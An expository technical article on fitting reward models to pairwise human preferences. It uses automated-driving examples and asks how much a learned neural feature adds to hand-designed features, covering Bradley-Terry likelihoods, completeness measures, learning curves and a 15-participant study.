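# How much learned reward features add when hand-designed features already predict a person's preferences

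## Reward models built from features and fitted to comparisons

A reward function gives each behaviour of a system a number, higher for behaviour that a person wants more. Planning software for a car or a robot searches for the behaviour with the highest number. A reward model is a reward function that researchers estimate from data about what people prefer, instead of writing it by hand. The data are often pairwise comparisons, in which a person picks one of two options. Roboticists use reward models to fit a machine's behaviour to its user, and developers of language models use them to train chatbots to give answers that people like.

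Driving is a common test case in the robotics work. For example, a car on a three-lane road might move from the right-hand lane into the middle one, near an automated car. The automated car should stay in its lane, keep up its speed, point along the road and avoid the other car, but it cannot do all of this perfectly at once. It can slow down and stay behind, or hold its speed and pass close by. Most drivers would prefer one of these rides to the other, but few could state how much speed they would give up for a given amount of clearance.

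Researchers ask people to compare trajectories mainly because comparing is easier than demonstrating or scoring them. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, point out that people struggle to demonstrate behaviour such as an aggressive driving manoeuvre, or to say how much numerical reward a trajectory should get. Demonstrations can mislead even when people can give them. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2021), in *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback*, cite research which suggests that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they do. Comparisons are also quick. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, hired contractors to compare pairs of short video clips, which took them three to five seconds per pair on average.

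Each answer to a comparison gives at most one bit of information, so much of the robotics literature is about choosing good questions. A question that is efficient in theory may be useless in practice if a person can't tell the options apart. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a car that has to narrow down a person's preferred merging speed between 20 and 30 miles per hour and offers a choice of 24.9 or 25.1.

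### Trajectories, features and weights

A trajectory is the sequence of states that a system passes through. For the car, one state records where both cars are at one moment, which way they point and how fast they go. A feature is a measurement of behaviour, and a hand-designed feature is one whose formula an engineer wrote. Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, used four of these for driving, all built so that higher is better:

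- The speed feature is $-(v-1)^2$, where $v$ is speed as a share of the maximum. At 80 per cent of full speed it equals −0.04.
- The heading feature is the sine of the car's angle: 1 when the car points straight down the road, −1 when it points backwards.
- The collision feature is $-\exp[-(7\Delta x^2+3\Delta y^2)]$, where $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ are the sideways and lengthways gaps between the cars. It is close to 0 when the cars are far apart and falls to −1 when they coincide. The factors 7 and 3 stretch the danger zone to the shape of a car.
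- The lane feature is $\exp(-d^2)$, where $d$ is the distance to the nearest lane centre. (The published table omits the minus sign, without which the feature would reward straying.)

To score a whole trajectory $\tau$, one adds up each feature over all its states and then takes a weighted sum of the totals:

$$R(\tau) = w \cdot \Phi(\tau), \qquad \Phi(\tau) = \sum_{t} \phi(x^t)$$

Here $\phi(x^t)$ is the list of feature values in the state at time $t$, $\Phi$ is the list of their totals, and $w$ is the list of weights, one per feature, that set how much each feature counts. In this design the engineer supplies $\phi$, and the comparisons are used only to find $w$.

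Designers choose different features even for the same kind of task. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) uses seven, including a preference for the right-hand lane and a penalty for reversing. Fitting the weights cannot add a feature that the designer left out. For instance, none of the four features above measures how abruptly the car brakes, so no setting of $w$ can penalise a sudden stop as such.

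### From a reward to a choice

People do not always pick the option that they would normally rate higher, so a reward model predicts a probability. Nearly all the work uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each option a positive strength and sets the chance of choosing A over B to A's share of the combined strength. If the strength is $e^{R}$, this becomes

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)}+e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(A)-R(B))}}$$

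The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in reward. As an invented example, suppose each trajectory has ten states. In trajectory A the car stays behind another car at 60 per cent of full speed. In trajectory B it keeps its speed, changes lane and passes close to the other car.

| Feature | Weight | Total for A | Total for B | Weight × (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane | 0.3 | 10.00 | 9.97 | 0.01 |
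| Speed | 0.6 | −1.60 | −0.10 | −0.90 |
| Heading | 0.2 | 10.00 | 9.90 | 0.02 |
| Collision | 0.7 | −0.50 | −3.00 | 1.75 |

The last column adds up to 0.88, and the logistic function of 0.88 is 0.71, so a person with these weights would choose the cautious trajectory about 71 per cent of the time. Someone with weights of 0.8 on speed and 0.3 on collisions would choose it about 40 per cent of the time.

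The formula uses only the difference in reward, so adding a constant to every reward doesn't change its predictions. Doubling all the weights keeps the options in the same order but raises the 71 per cent to 85. The overall size of the weights therefore reflects how consistently the person chooses, and their proportions reflect what the person cares about.

The logistic curve is a fairly strong assumption about people. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give one set of conditions that yields it: every option has a fixed true value, each judge perceives that value with a personal bias, and the difference between two such biases follows a logistic distribution. If that difference is Gaussian instead, the result is an older model by the psychologist Louis Thurstone. Christiano and colleagues adjusted the logistic formula by assuming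 a 10 per cent chance that the person answers at random, since people sometimes make mistakes even when one option is far better.

### Fitting the weights

There are two usual ways to get from a pile of answers to a set of weights. Maximum likelihood looks for the weights under which the recorded answers were most probable. In practice this means minimising the average of

$$-\log \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(\text{chosen})-R(\text{rejected}))}}$$

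over all the comparisons. With a linear reward this is a familiar piece of statistics, logistic regression on the difference between the two lists of feature totals, and Sun and colleagues trace the idea to a paper of 1973. An optimiser works through the answers and shifts each weight in proportion to two things: how much the options differ on that feature, and how much probability the model had given to the answer that the person rejected. If the person in the example picks A, the collision weight goes up by 0.73 times the step size (0.29 × 2.5) and the speed weight comes down by 0.44 times. The lane weight hardly moves. Both trajectories score almost the same on lane keeping, so the answer holds next to no evidence about it, and a thousand more questions of the same sort would leave that weight nearly as uncertain as before.

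Bayesian fitting keeps a probability distribution over possible weights. After each answer, it multiplies the probability of each candidate $w$ by the probability of that answer under $w$, then rescales the results to sum to 1. If the cautious and fast drivers from above are the only candidates and each starts at 50 per cent, a choice of A raises the cautious driver's probability to 0.71 / (0.71 + 0.40), or 64 per cent. Real systems do the same for a continuous range of weights and represent the result by random samples. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, also cap the length of $w$ at 1, because $w$ and any positive multiple of it rank trajectories identically. The spread of the distribution shows which weights are still uncertain, so the software can select the next question to reduce that uncertainty.

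### Measuring how well a model predicts

Researchers test a fitted model on comparisons held out of the fitting, because a flexible enough model can reproduce the answers it was fitted to without predicting new ones. The simplest measure is held-out accuracy, the share of these comparisons in which the model gives the higher reward to the option the person chose. Accuracy ignores the model's confidence, so a prediction made with 51 per cent probability counts the same as one made with 99 per cent.

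Log loss depends on the predicted probabilities, so it can distinguish two models that have the same accuracy when one has far better probabilities. It is the average negative log-likelihood, the quantity that maximum likelihood minimises, calculated on the held-out comparisons. In the example, the model's loss would be 0.35 if the person chose A and 1.23 if the person chose B, against 0.69 either way for a model that always predicts 50 per cent.

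A third measure, the AUC, is the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. A positive case might be a pair in which the person chose the first option. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, so uniform overconfidence doesn't lower it. Which measure matters depends on how the model will be used. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model used to pick the best response only needs to get the order right.

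### Where the features come from

The Bradley-Terry formula works for any reward function. What separates the designs is the origin of the features.

The design described so far, in which engineers write the features and the comparisons determine the weights, can use more than four or seven features. Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023) consulted engineers and arrived at 30 features for a model of fast-jet handling in *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

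A second design does not use a list of hand-designed features. Christiano and colleagues trained a deep neural network that takes in raw observations, such as video game frames, and outputs a reward for each moment. They summed these rewards over each clip and fitted the network with the same formula. Language-model developers do something similar. In the standard design, described in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a language model processes the prompt and the answer, and a small linear layer turns its final internal state, a long vector, into a score. The score is still a weighted sum of features, but the features are now the entries of that vector. Nobody wrote them, and few have an obvious meaning.

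The mixed model keeps the engineer's list and adds to it. Katz and colleagues write the reward in each state as

$$r(x^t) = w_{hc} \cdot \phi_{hc}(x^t) + w_{nn} \cdot \phi_{nn}(x^t)$$

where $\phi_{hc}$ holds the hand-designed features and $\phi_{nn}$ is the output of a neural network, squeezed into the range from −1 to 1 so that it is comparable in size to the others. The person's choices determine both sets of weights and the network itself. If $w_{nn}$ is zero, the hand-designed model comes back exactly, which makes the mixed model a convenient instrument: the difference between the two on held-out comparisons estimates what the learned feature adds, provided that both had their hand-designed weights fitted with equal care. The difference can be negative. A network with many parameters and few answers to go on may pick up accidents of those answers.

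Early work on learning rewards mostly assumed a linear function of hand-designed features. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues moved to networks on raw inputs, using 700 comparisons for each simulated robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game. This was about a hundred times as many comparisons as in the closest earlier work, but the clips were so short that the human time rose less than tenfold. Networks have since become the norm for text, where nobody can write down an adequate list of features. However, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) explains that, in learning from demonstrations, a flexible network can account for the same data in many different ways, and it takes a large and varied dataset to rule out the wrong ones. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Biyik, Huynh and colleagues)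 describes the same trade-off between flexibility and the amount of data needed.

Researchers still use hand-designed features because a short list of them needs few answers to fit, and the weights are easier to interpret than the parameters of a deep network. Bıyık and Sadigh asked ten people 150 driving questions each and saw safe and sensible driving after about 70, though the speed was fixed and only the steering was optimised. They could also tell from the fitted weights that two of the ten differed from the rest over collisions. One preferred hitting the other car to leaving the road. The second mistook some of the collisions for near misses and would accept them to keep up speed.

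The value of adding learned features to a hand-designed model depends on why the hand-designed model still makes errors. Suppose that four features and their weights already predict most of a driver's held-out choices. A learned feature can help if the remaining errors come from some aspect of the behaviour that the four features do not capture. It won't fix errors that come from weights that need more comparisons to estimate well, or from a driver who would answer the same question differently tomorrow. Katz and colleagues tested with 15 drivers how much a learned feature adds when the hand-designed model already predicts well, and at what point further comparisons stop helping.

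## What theory says about the possible gain

A learned feature can improve a reward model in two ways. It can add information about the two options that the hand-designed features miss, or it can correct how the model combines those features. Information theory quantifies each gain, and their sum is an upper limit on what any learned feature could add, however large the network or dataset.

### When the hand-designed features are enough

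Let $X$ stand for a pair of trajectories in full detail, $F$ for the hand-designed feature totals of both trajectories, and $Y$ for the person's answer. The features are sufficient if

$$p(Y \mid X) = p(Y \mid F)$$

for every pair that has a chance of coming up. Someone who knows the feature totals could then watch both trajectories from start to finish and predict the choice no better than before.

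Sufficiency is a property of the features, not of the formula that turns them into a prediction, so a weighted sum of sufficient features may still predict badly. Sufficiency also depends on which pairs are being compared. Suppose a passenger hates hard braking, which no feature measures, but in all the pairs the car brakes hard exactly when another car is close. The braking can then be inferred from the collision totals, so the features are sufficient. If the pairs also include hard braking on an empty road, the features are no longer sufficient.

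To measure how far a set of features falls short, one needs the entropy of a choice, written $H$. It is the average log loss of a forecaster who knows the true probabilities: 0.693 for a choice that goes either way equally often, 0.325 for one that goes the same way nine times out of ten, and 0 for a certain one. The conditional mutual information is the amount by which the entropy falls when the forecaster, who already has $F$, also gets to see $X$:

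$$I(Y;X \mid F) = H(Y \mid F) - H(Y \mid X)$$

A theorem in *Efficient Approximate Solutions to Mutual Information Based Global Feature Selection* (2017) implies that the gain from adding learned reward features is never negative, and that it is zero exactly when the hand-designed features are sufficient.

A real reward model does not have the true probabilities. It supplies its own estimate, $q(Y \mid F)$. Brown, Pocock and colleagues (2012), in *Conditional Likelihood Maximisation*, split the log loss of such a model by multiplying and dividing by the true probabilities. For a single answer,

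$$-\log q(Y \mid F) = \log\frac{p(Y \mid F)}{q(Y \mid F)} + \log\frac{p(Y \mid X)}{p(Y \mid F)} - \log p(Y \mid X)$$

and the average over many pairs and answers is

$$L(q) = D + I(Y;X \mid F) + H(Y \mid X)$$

Here $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones given the same features. It is zero only if the model converts every set of feature totals into the right probability, so it measures the loss due to a wrong formula. The mutual information $I(Y;X \mid F)$ measures the loss due to information missing from the features. $H(Y \mid X)$ is the loss due to the person's own inconsistency, which no model can remove. Extra features can therefore reduce the log loss by at most $D + I(Y;X \mid F)$. This bound applies to all learned features, because they are all calculated from $X$.

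### Missing information and wrong formulas

A simple example shows how hand-designed features can miss information about a preference. A car drives straight along an empty road in the centre of its lane. On ride A it slows evenly, through 100, 90, 80, 70 and 60 per cent of full speed. On ride B it lurches through the same five speeds in the order 100, 60, 90, 70, 80. The speed feature adds up to −0.30 on both rides, and the totals for lane, heading and collision also match, so any reward computed from those totals is the same for both. If the passenger picks the smooth ride nine times out of ten, the model's log loss on this pair is 0.693, against 0.325 for a forecaster who knows the true odds. The difference of 0.368 is entirely due to missing information, so changing the weights or the formula applied to the totals cannot reduce it. A learned feature computed from one state at a time, as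 in the mixed model of Katz and colleagues, would also help little, because a state includes the car's speed but not its change in speed. The network would need acceleration among its inputs.

A hand-designed feature can predict preferences poorly because its formula is wrong, even when it captures all the relevant information. Suppose three rides of ten states each have constant speeds of 60, 80 and 100 per cent, and their speed features total −1.6, −0.4 and 0. The driver picks the 80 per cent ride over either of the others nine times out of ten. The total reveals the speed exactly, but a positive weight on the feature ranks the fastest ride first, and a negative weight ranks the slowest first. If the favourite is compared with each of the others equally often, the best weight is about 0.86, which gives the favourite a 74 per cent chance against the slow ride and 41 per cent against the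 fast one. The average log loss is then 0.627, while the lowest possible is 0.325. An engineer could close the whole gap by adding the feature $-(v-0.8)^2$, which contains no new information about the ride.

A mixed model can therefore beat a hand-designed one even if the engineers overlooked nothing, because the network may only have changed how the reward depends on speed. Researchers can check this by fitting a third model, a flexible function of the hand-designed totals alone. With enough data, its gain over the weighted sum estimates the accuracy lost to the wrong formula, and any further gain from the mixed model estimates the value of the new information. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) explains that a model well short of the best achievable accuracy for its inputs needs a better formula, while a model already close to that limit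 needs new variables, since a new formula can add little.

Whether a model lacks a feature or combines its features wrongly depends on what counts as a feature. For a driver who judges a ride by its closest approach to another car, a model that has only the total of the ten collision values lacks the information it needs. A model that keeps all ten values has that information but uses it wrongly if it adds them up instead of taking the lowest.

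### The noise ceiling and completeness

If a person would pick A over B 80 per cent of the time on repeated asking, the best possible guess is A, and it is right 80 per cent of the time. The noise ceiling is the average of this best rate over all the pairs:

$$\text{ceiling} = \mathbb{E}\left[\max(p,\,1-p)\right]$$

where $p$ is the true chance that the person picks the first option. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, work with the corresponding error rate, which they call irreducible error, and they use it to show why accuracy alone is hard to interpret. An accuracy of 55 per cent would be a striking success in predicting whether a share price will rise or fall from its past returns. It would be a dreadful result in predicting the movement of the Earth.

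They propose to measure a model by its completeness, the share of the achievable improvement that it attains:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{E_{\text{naive}} - E_{\text{model}}}{E_{\text{naive}} - E_{\text{best}}}$$

$E_{\text{naive}}$ is the error of a simple baseline, $E_{\text{model}}$ the error of the model with its best parameters, and $E_{\text{best}}$ the irreducible error. For pairwise comparisons the natural baseline is a coin flip, and the formula becomes (accuracy − 50%) / (ceiling − 50%). A reward model with 80 per cent accuracy is 94 per cent complete if the ceiling is 82 per cent, but 67 per cent complete if the ceiling is 95 per cent, so we can't tell from accuracy alone how much is left to learn. Fudenberg and colleagues found this problem in data on people's first moves in unfamiliar games. One model had an error of 49 per cent on one set of games and 44 per cent on another,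 yet was about equally complete on both.

The best achievable error depends on which features the ideal predictor may use. A hand-designed model with the right formula is 100 per cent complete relative to its own features, but it may be much less complete relative to the full trajectories. The second figure is the relevant one when a learned feature draws on the trajectories.

The ceiling must also be estimated from data. Fudenberg and colleagues use a lookup table, which stores the most common answer (or the average one) to each distinct question and predicts new answers from it. This requires many answers per question, but a driver who compares 100 pairs of trajectories usually sees each pair once. An alternative is to ask the same person some questions twice. If the person prefers the first trajectory in a pair with probability $p$, their two answers agree with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$.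 If the overall agreement rate is $a$, the ceiling lies between $a$ and $\tfrac{1}{2}(1+\sqrt{2a-1})$. A person who repeats 80 per cent of their answers has a ceiling between 80 and 89 per cent. This assumes that the person answers afresh the second time, because remembering the first answer would make the agreement rate too high. If several raters have different tastes, a single model shared between them has a lower ceiling than separate models would.

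Liang describes another substitute, which is to train a flexible machine-learning algorithm and treat its error as the lowest achievable. The algorithm's error may be higher than the true minimum, particularly when there is little data. The denominator is then too small, and the hand-designed model looks more complete than it is.

### Which pairs the researchers ask about

The following invented example shows how much these figures depend on the questions. The hand-designed features leave out something the person cares about. In 90 per cent of the pairs the two options are equal on the omitted feature, and the person chooses the hand-designed model's favourite 85 per cent of the time. In 5 per cent the omitted feature also favours that option, and the person chooses it 95 per cent of the time. In the last 5 per cent the omitted feature points the other way, and the person chooses the model's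 favourite only 30 per cent of the time. The hand-designed model's accuracy is

$$0.90 \times 0.85 + 0.05 \times 0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.30 = 82.75\%$$

An ideal model would make the same pick in the first two kinds of pair and the opposite pick in the third, where it would be right 70 per cent of the time. Its overall accuracy of 84.75 per cent is the noise ceiling. Completeness is 32.75 / 34.75, or about 94 per cent, so a learned feature could add at most two percentage points of accuracy.

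Now suppose the researchers ask the same person different questions. The omitted feature differs in half of all pairs, and when it differs, it is as likely to count against the option the model ranks higher as to support it. The person's tastes, the features and the three choice rates stay the same.

| | Omitted feature differs in 10% of pairs | Omitted feature differs in 50% of pairs |
|---|---|---|
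| Accuracy of hand-designed model | 82.75% | 73.75% |
| Noise ceiling | 84.75% | 83.75% |
| Completeness, by accuracy | 94% | 70% |
| Log loss of hand-designed model | 0.460 | 0.576 |
| Lowest possible log loss | 0.421 | 0.414 |
| Completeness, by log loss | 86% | 42% |

The possible gain in accuracy has grown from two points to ten. (The log losses assume that the hand-designed model gives its favourite the same probability in every pair, and that this probability is correct on average.) A finding that hand-designed features are 94 per cent complete therefore applies to a particular person, set of features and set of questions. Fudenberg and colleagues make the same point about economic experiments, where the analyst often chooses which lotteries or games to run and completeness changes with the choice. They would like the mix of questions to match what is economically relevant, but admit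 that researchers may not know what that is. For an automated car, the relevant mix would be the choices it will face on the road.

Completeness is lower by log loss than by accuracy because accuracy rises only when new information changes the favourite. When the omitted feature supports the model's pick, the correct probability for that pick rises from about 83 to 95 per cent, which improves the log loss but not the accuracy. *A Unified View of Causal and Non-causal Feature Selection* (2018) treats minimising the conditional entropy as equivalent to minimising the error rate. This is not true in general, because if the omitted feature only ever supported the favourite, including it would lower the entropy and leave the error rate unchanged. *Feature Selection via Mutual Information* (2019) points out a weaker link, through bounds on the ideal classification error that include conditional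 mutual information. For two options, Pinsker's inequality implies that missing information worth $I$ in log loss can raise the best accuracy by at most $\sqrt{I/2}$. In the 10 per cent case, this bound is 14 percentage points, while the true gain is two.

Neither measure is the only correct one. In *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information*, Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014) require that processing the data cannot make side information look more valuable. With three or more possible outcomes, log loss is the only measure that meets this requirement, up to a scale factor. A pairwise comparison has two outcomes, and for that case they prove that a family of measures meets it, including accuracy. In *Theory as Data Compression*, Cueva (2026) defines a version of completeness using log loss, which takes the entropy as the best attainable value and penalizes each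 model for its flexibility.

At the extreme, the omitted feature never differs between the two options. The hand-designed model then has an accuracy of 85 per cent and a completeness of 100 per cent, although it lacks something the person cares about. Adding the feature would not help, because the answers hold no evidence about its weight. The same problem arises if two features always change in fixed proportion, for example if a gain in speed always comes with a proportional loss of clearance. The answers then determine one combination of the two weights, but not each weight separately. In general, when maximum-likelihood weights exist, they are unique only if the differences between the options span every direction in the space of features, as *An improper estimator with optimal excess risk in misspecified density estimation* (2019) states for logistic regression. A Bayesian fit still produces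 an estimate, but in directions where the options never differ, that estimate is just the prior.

When a feature varies only slightly, like lane keeping in the earlier driving example, the data only weakly determine its weight. Cueva describes an equivalent problem in research on risk. When the payoffs of the lotteries in an experiment vary little, a change in the curvature of a person's utility function hardly changes the predicted answers, so the experiment provides little evidence about curvature.

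### What more comparisons do

The loss $D + I(Y;X \mid F) + H(Y \mid X)$ describes a model with its best possible weights. Weights fitted to $n$ answers miss the best ones by some amount, and this adds estimation error. For a correctly specified model with $k$ weights, the expected log loss on new pairs is roughly

$$L(n) \approx L^{*} + \frac{k}{2n}$$

where $L^{*}$ is the loss with the best weights $w^{*}$. The argument has two steps. Close to $w^{*}$ the loss is shaped like a bowl, so an error in the weights costs about $\tfrac{1}{2}(\hat w - w^{*})^{\top} J (\hat w - w^{*})$, where the matrix $J$, the Fisher information, describes how steeply the bowl curves in each direction. Maximum-likelihood estimates scatter around $w^{*}$ with covariance $J^{-1}/n$. The average cost is therefore $\tfrac{1}{2n}\,\mathrm{tr}(JJ^{-1})$, which equals $k/(2n)$. Steep directions are costly to get wrong,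 but the answers also determine them more precisely. The two effects cancel, and every weight costs $1/(2n)$ whatever it measures.

Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada (2024), in *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression*, give the exact version, in which $2n$ times the excess loss tends to a chi-squared distribution with $k$ degrees of freedom, whose mean is $k$. Amari and Murata (1993), in *Statistical Theory of Learning Curves under Entropic Loss Criterion*, derived the law for a much wider class of models and found that the loss on the fitted data approaches the same limit from below, at the same rate. With four weights and 100 answers, the loss is about 0.02 above the limit on new pairs and about 0.02 below it on the fitted pairs.

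Estimation error in four weights adds 0.04 to the loss after 50 comparisons, 0.02 after 100 and 0.01 after 200. The aircraft model of Bewley and colleagues had 30 features, and 30 freely fitted weights would still add 0.15 after 100 comparisons. In the 10 per cent example, the missing feature adds 0.039, about as much as estimation error in four weights adds after 51 comparisons. With more comparisons than that, the missing feature adds more to the hand-designed model's loss than estimation error does. Further comparisons still reduce the loss a little, but even an unlimited number could not bring it below 0.460.

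The loss of every misspecified model levels off at a floor of this kind, which exceeds the person's own entropy by the loss from missing information plus the loss from the wrong formula. *Four Types of Learning Curves* (Amari et al., 1992) lists this shape, $c + a/n$, as typical for a probabilistic model that learns from noisy answers. The excess loss above the floor is no longer exactly $k/(2n)$. Chardon and colleagues note that its limiting distribution is different and depends on the data. In Amari and Murata's formula, an effective complexity replaces the number of parameters, and the two are equal only when the model contains the truth.

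A more flexible model has a lower floor and more to estimate. Suppose a second model has 24 weights instead of four, can represent the person's choices perfectly, and follows the same law. In the 10 per cent example the two expected log losses are:

| Comparisons | Hand-designed, 4 weights | Flexible, 24 weights |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.500 | 0.661 |
| 100 | 0.480 | 0.541 |
| 250 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
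| 1,000 | 0.462 | 0.433 |
| No limit | 0.460 | 0.421 |

The curves cross where the extra estimation error equals $\Delta$, the difference between the floors. This happens at $n = (k_2 - k_1)/(2\,\Delta)$, or about 257 comparisons here. If the omitted feature differs in half of all pairs, $\Delta$ is 0.162 and the curves cross at about 62 comparisons, although the approximation is shaky with so few answers per weight. Better questions can therefore help a flexible model as much as several times more data. If the hand-designed features are sufficient and the formula is right, $\Delta$ is zero. The curves then never cross, and the 20 extra weights only add error, by an amount that shrinks as $10/n$.

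Data from Fudenberg and colleagues show a crossing of this sort. They asked people to invent random-looking strings of eight coin flips, then predicted the last flip from the first seven with a lookup table of 128 rows. The table did worse than always predicting 50 per cent when it used 10 or 20 per cent of the data, but better from 30 per cent onwards.

### When the approximation holds

The $k/(2n)$ rule assumes that the answers are independent, that the person's tastes stay fixed throughout, and that $n$ is large compared with $k$. It also assumes that exactly one setting of the weights yields the true probabilities and that the pairs used for fitting and testing come from the same source. Robotics researchers often break this last condition on purpose by using software that selects informative questions. The excess loss then becomes roughly $\tfrac{1}{2n}\,\mathrm{tr}(J_{\text{test}}J_{\text{fit}}^{-1})$,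 where $J_{\text{test}}$ and $J_{\text{fit}}$ are the information matrices for the test pairs and the fitted pairs. Well-chosen questions make this smaller than $k/(2n)$, so the model needs fewer answers to approach the lowest loss that its features and formula allow, but they cannot reduce that minimum for test pairs of a given kind.

With very few answers, maximum likelihood may fail. If some set of weights reproduces every answer, doubling those weights always raises the likelihood, so no best estimate exists. A result Thomas Cover published in 1965 implies that if a person answers eight questions about four features by flipping a coin, the chance that some weights reproduce all eight answers is one half. Chardon and colleagues explain that such a perfect fit is more likely when the person answers more consistently. A consistent person's answers quickly reveal the proportions of the weights,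 but their overall size remains hard to estimate, and the fitted probabilities tend to be overconfident. Accuracy depends only on the proportions, so it can level off while the log loss is still improving. A prior or a cap on the length of $w$, such as the one Bıyık and Sadigh used, keeps the weights finite.

The number of weights is also a crude measure of flexibility in small samples. Cueva simulated answers to 50 lotteries and compared two theories of risky choice, each with two parameters. One theory could fit a much wider range of behaviour than the other. When the more restrictive theory had generated the data, standard criteria that count parameters selected it only 48 per cent of the time.

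The rule breaks down for a neural network with more parameters than data. It gives a network with 10,000 parameters and 200 answers an excess loss of 25, although always predicting 50 per cent gives a loss of only 0.69. The figure is meaningless because the derivation assumes a bowl-shaped loss with a single lowest point, which a network doesn't have. For example, swapping two hidden units changes the parameters but not the predictions. The problem is more serious in the mixed model. If the hand-designed features already suffice, the best weight on the learned feature, $w_{nn}$, is zero, and the parameters inside the network then have no effect on the predictions. The matrix $J$ therefore has no inverse, so counting parameters can't provide the estimate we want here, which is how much an unnecessary network adds to the loss.

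Statisticians call such models singular, and their loss can be much lower than the count suggests. Nagayasu and Watanabe (2020), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique*, note that Bayesian inference is known to have a small generalisation loss in models without a unique best parameter. The theory replaces $k/2$ with a number called the learning coefficient, which equals $k/2$ for ordinary models and is usually smaller for singular ones. *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss* (2025) presents a way to estimate it from data. These results describe Bayesian averaging over many parameter settings as $n$ grows large, whereas developers usually train a network to a single setting on whatever answers they have. If that network can reproduce all the answers, unrestrained maximum likelihood pushes its probabilities towards 0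 and 1, and a single wrong prediction made with 99.9 per cent confidence adds 6.9 to the loss. How far it pushes them depends on when the developers stop training and how strongly they penalise large weights. No formula in $k$ and $n$ captures this, so researchers have to fit both models to growing subsets of the answers and compare them on held-out pairs to find where the curves cross.

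## A driving study with 15 users

Fifteen people each answered 100 questions about simulated driving. Katz and colleagues then compared how well a hand-designed model and a mixed one predicted held-out answers from the same people. The mixed model predicted better for 14 of the 15, by 2 to 21 per cent. The improvements tended to be small for people whose choices the hand-designed model already predicted well, and User 3, whose choices that model predicted best, saw no improvement.

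The study gives good evidence that the mixed model predicted better on average. It gives much weaker evidence that a better hand-designed model leaves less to gain. The four hand-designed features may have captured nearly everything user 3 cared about and missed something that the others cared about, but noise in the test alone would tend to produce the same pattern.

### How the software chose the questions

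Both models used the lane, speed, heading and collision features described earlier, which Katz and colleagues based on those of Bıyık and Sadigh. The companion code by Katz, Maleki and colleagues, *FeatureLearningPrefs*, plays the two trajectories in each pair as videos in separate windows. The software generated the pairs from the hand-designed features and kept an estimate of the four feature weights while the participant answered.

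Bıyık and Sadigh describe one common way to choose such questions, volume removal, which they take from the 2017 work of Sadigh and colleagues. Each answer lowers the probability of some of the 1,000 candidate sets of weights that the software has sampled, and the total probability lost is the "volume" removed. The software looks for the pair of trajectories where even the less informative of the two answers would remove as much as possible. To speed up the calculation, Bıyık and Sadigh replace the logistic formula with

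$$p(I \mid w) \approx \min\left(1,\; e^{\,I\, w \cdot \psi}\right)$$

where $\psi$ is the difference between the feature totals of A and B, and $I$ is +1 if the person picks A and −1 if the person picks B. A candidate that agrees with the answer keeps all its probability. One that had put the rejected option ahead by a reward of 2 keeps $e^{-2}$, or 14 per cent. The best question therefore splits the candidates into two camps of about equal weight that disagree strongly.

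If two trajectories have the same feature totals, $\psi$ is zero, so every candidate is compatible with either answer and the question rules none of them out. Software that follows this rule would not ask the passenger to compare the smooth and lurching rides described earlier, however much the passenger minded the difference. Katz and colleagues also generated their pairs from the four hand-designed features, so their questions covered anything else only by chance.

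### How the learned feature works

The learned feature is the output of a neural network that takes in four numbers describing the state at one moment. The network has one hidden layer of 100 units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the four inputs, adds a constant, and replaces a negative result with zero. The output unit computes a weighted sum of the 100 results, adds a constant, and applies tanh, which keeps the output between −1 and 1. The network has 601 parameters (500 weights and 101 constants), compared with four in the hand-designed model.

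Katz and colleagues trained the network jointly with the weights on all five features. If the model gave probability $p$ to the answer that the person went on to give, the log-likelihood of that answer changes with a network parameter $\theta$ at the rate

$$\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial \theta} = (1-p)\, w_{nn}\left[\sum_t \frac{\partial \phi_{nn}(x^t_{\text{chosen}})}{\partial \theta} - \sum_t \frac{\partial \phi_{nn}(x^t_{\text{rejected}})}{\partial \theta}\right]$$

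If $w_{nn}$ is positive, training raises the learned feature in the states of the chosen trajectory and lowers it in the states of the rejected one. As with the hand-designed weights, an answer has little effect if the two trajectories are similar or the model already expected it. The network therefore learns mainly from choices that the hand-designed features fail to explain, which is what one wants from an added feature. (The loss formula in the paper seems to have a sign error as printed, like the lane feature.)

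Katz and colleagues used 70 of each person's 100 answers for training and 30 for validation. Training results depend on the network's random starting values, so they trained 40 networks and kept the five with the highest validation accuracy. Each validation answer changes accuracy by 3.3 percentage points, so the selection depends partly on chance. This inflates the selected networks' validation scores but not their test scores, because the test used a separate set of 75 pairs, the same for every participant.

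### The size of the gains

With 75 test pairs, each answer changes accuracy by 1.3 percentage points. If the published improvements are in percentage points, the smallest means one or two more pairs predicted correctly, and the largest about 16 more. The paper shows each person's accuracy as a bar, without numbers.

A difference of one or two pairs is very weak evidence about an individual. Suppose the two models disagree on 15 of the 75 pairs, and the mixed model is right on nine of them. The gain is then 4 points, with a standard error of about 5. A gain of 21 points is too large to be explained by noise of this size, although the largest of 15 noisy results probably overstates that person's true gain.

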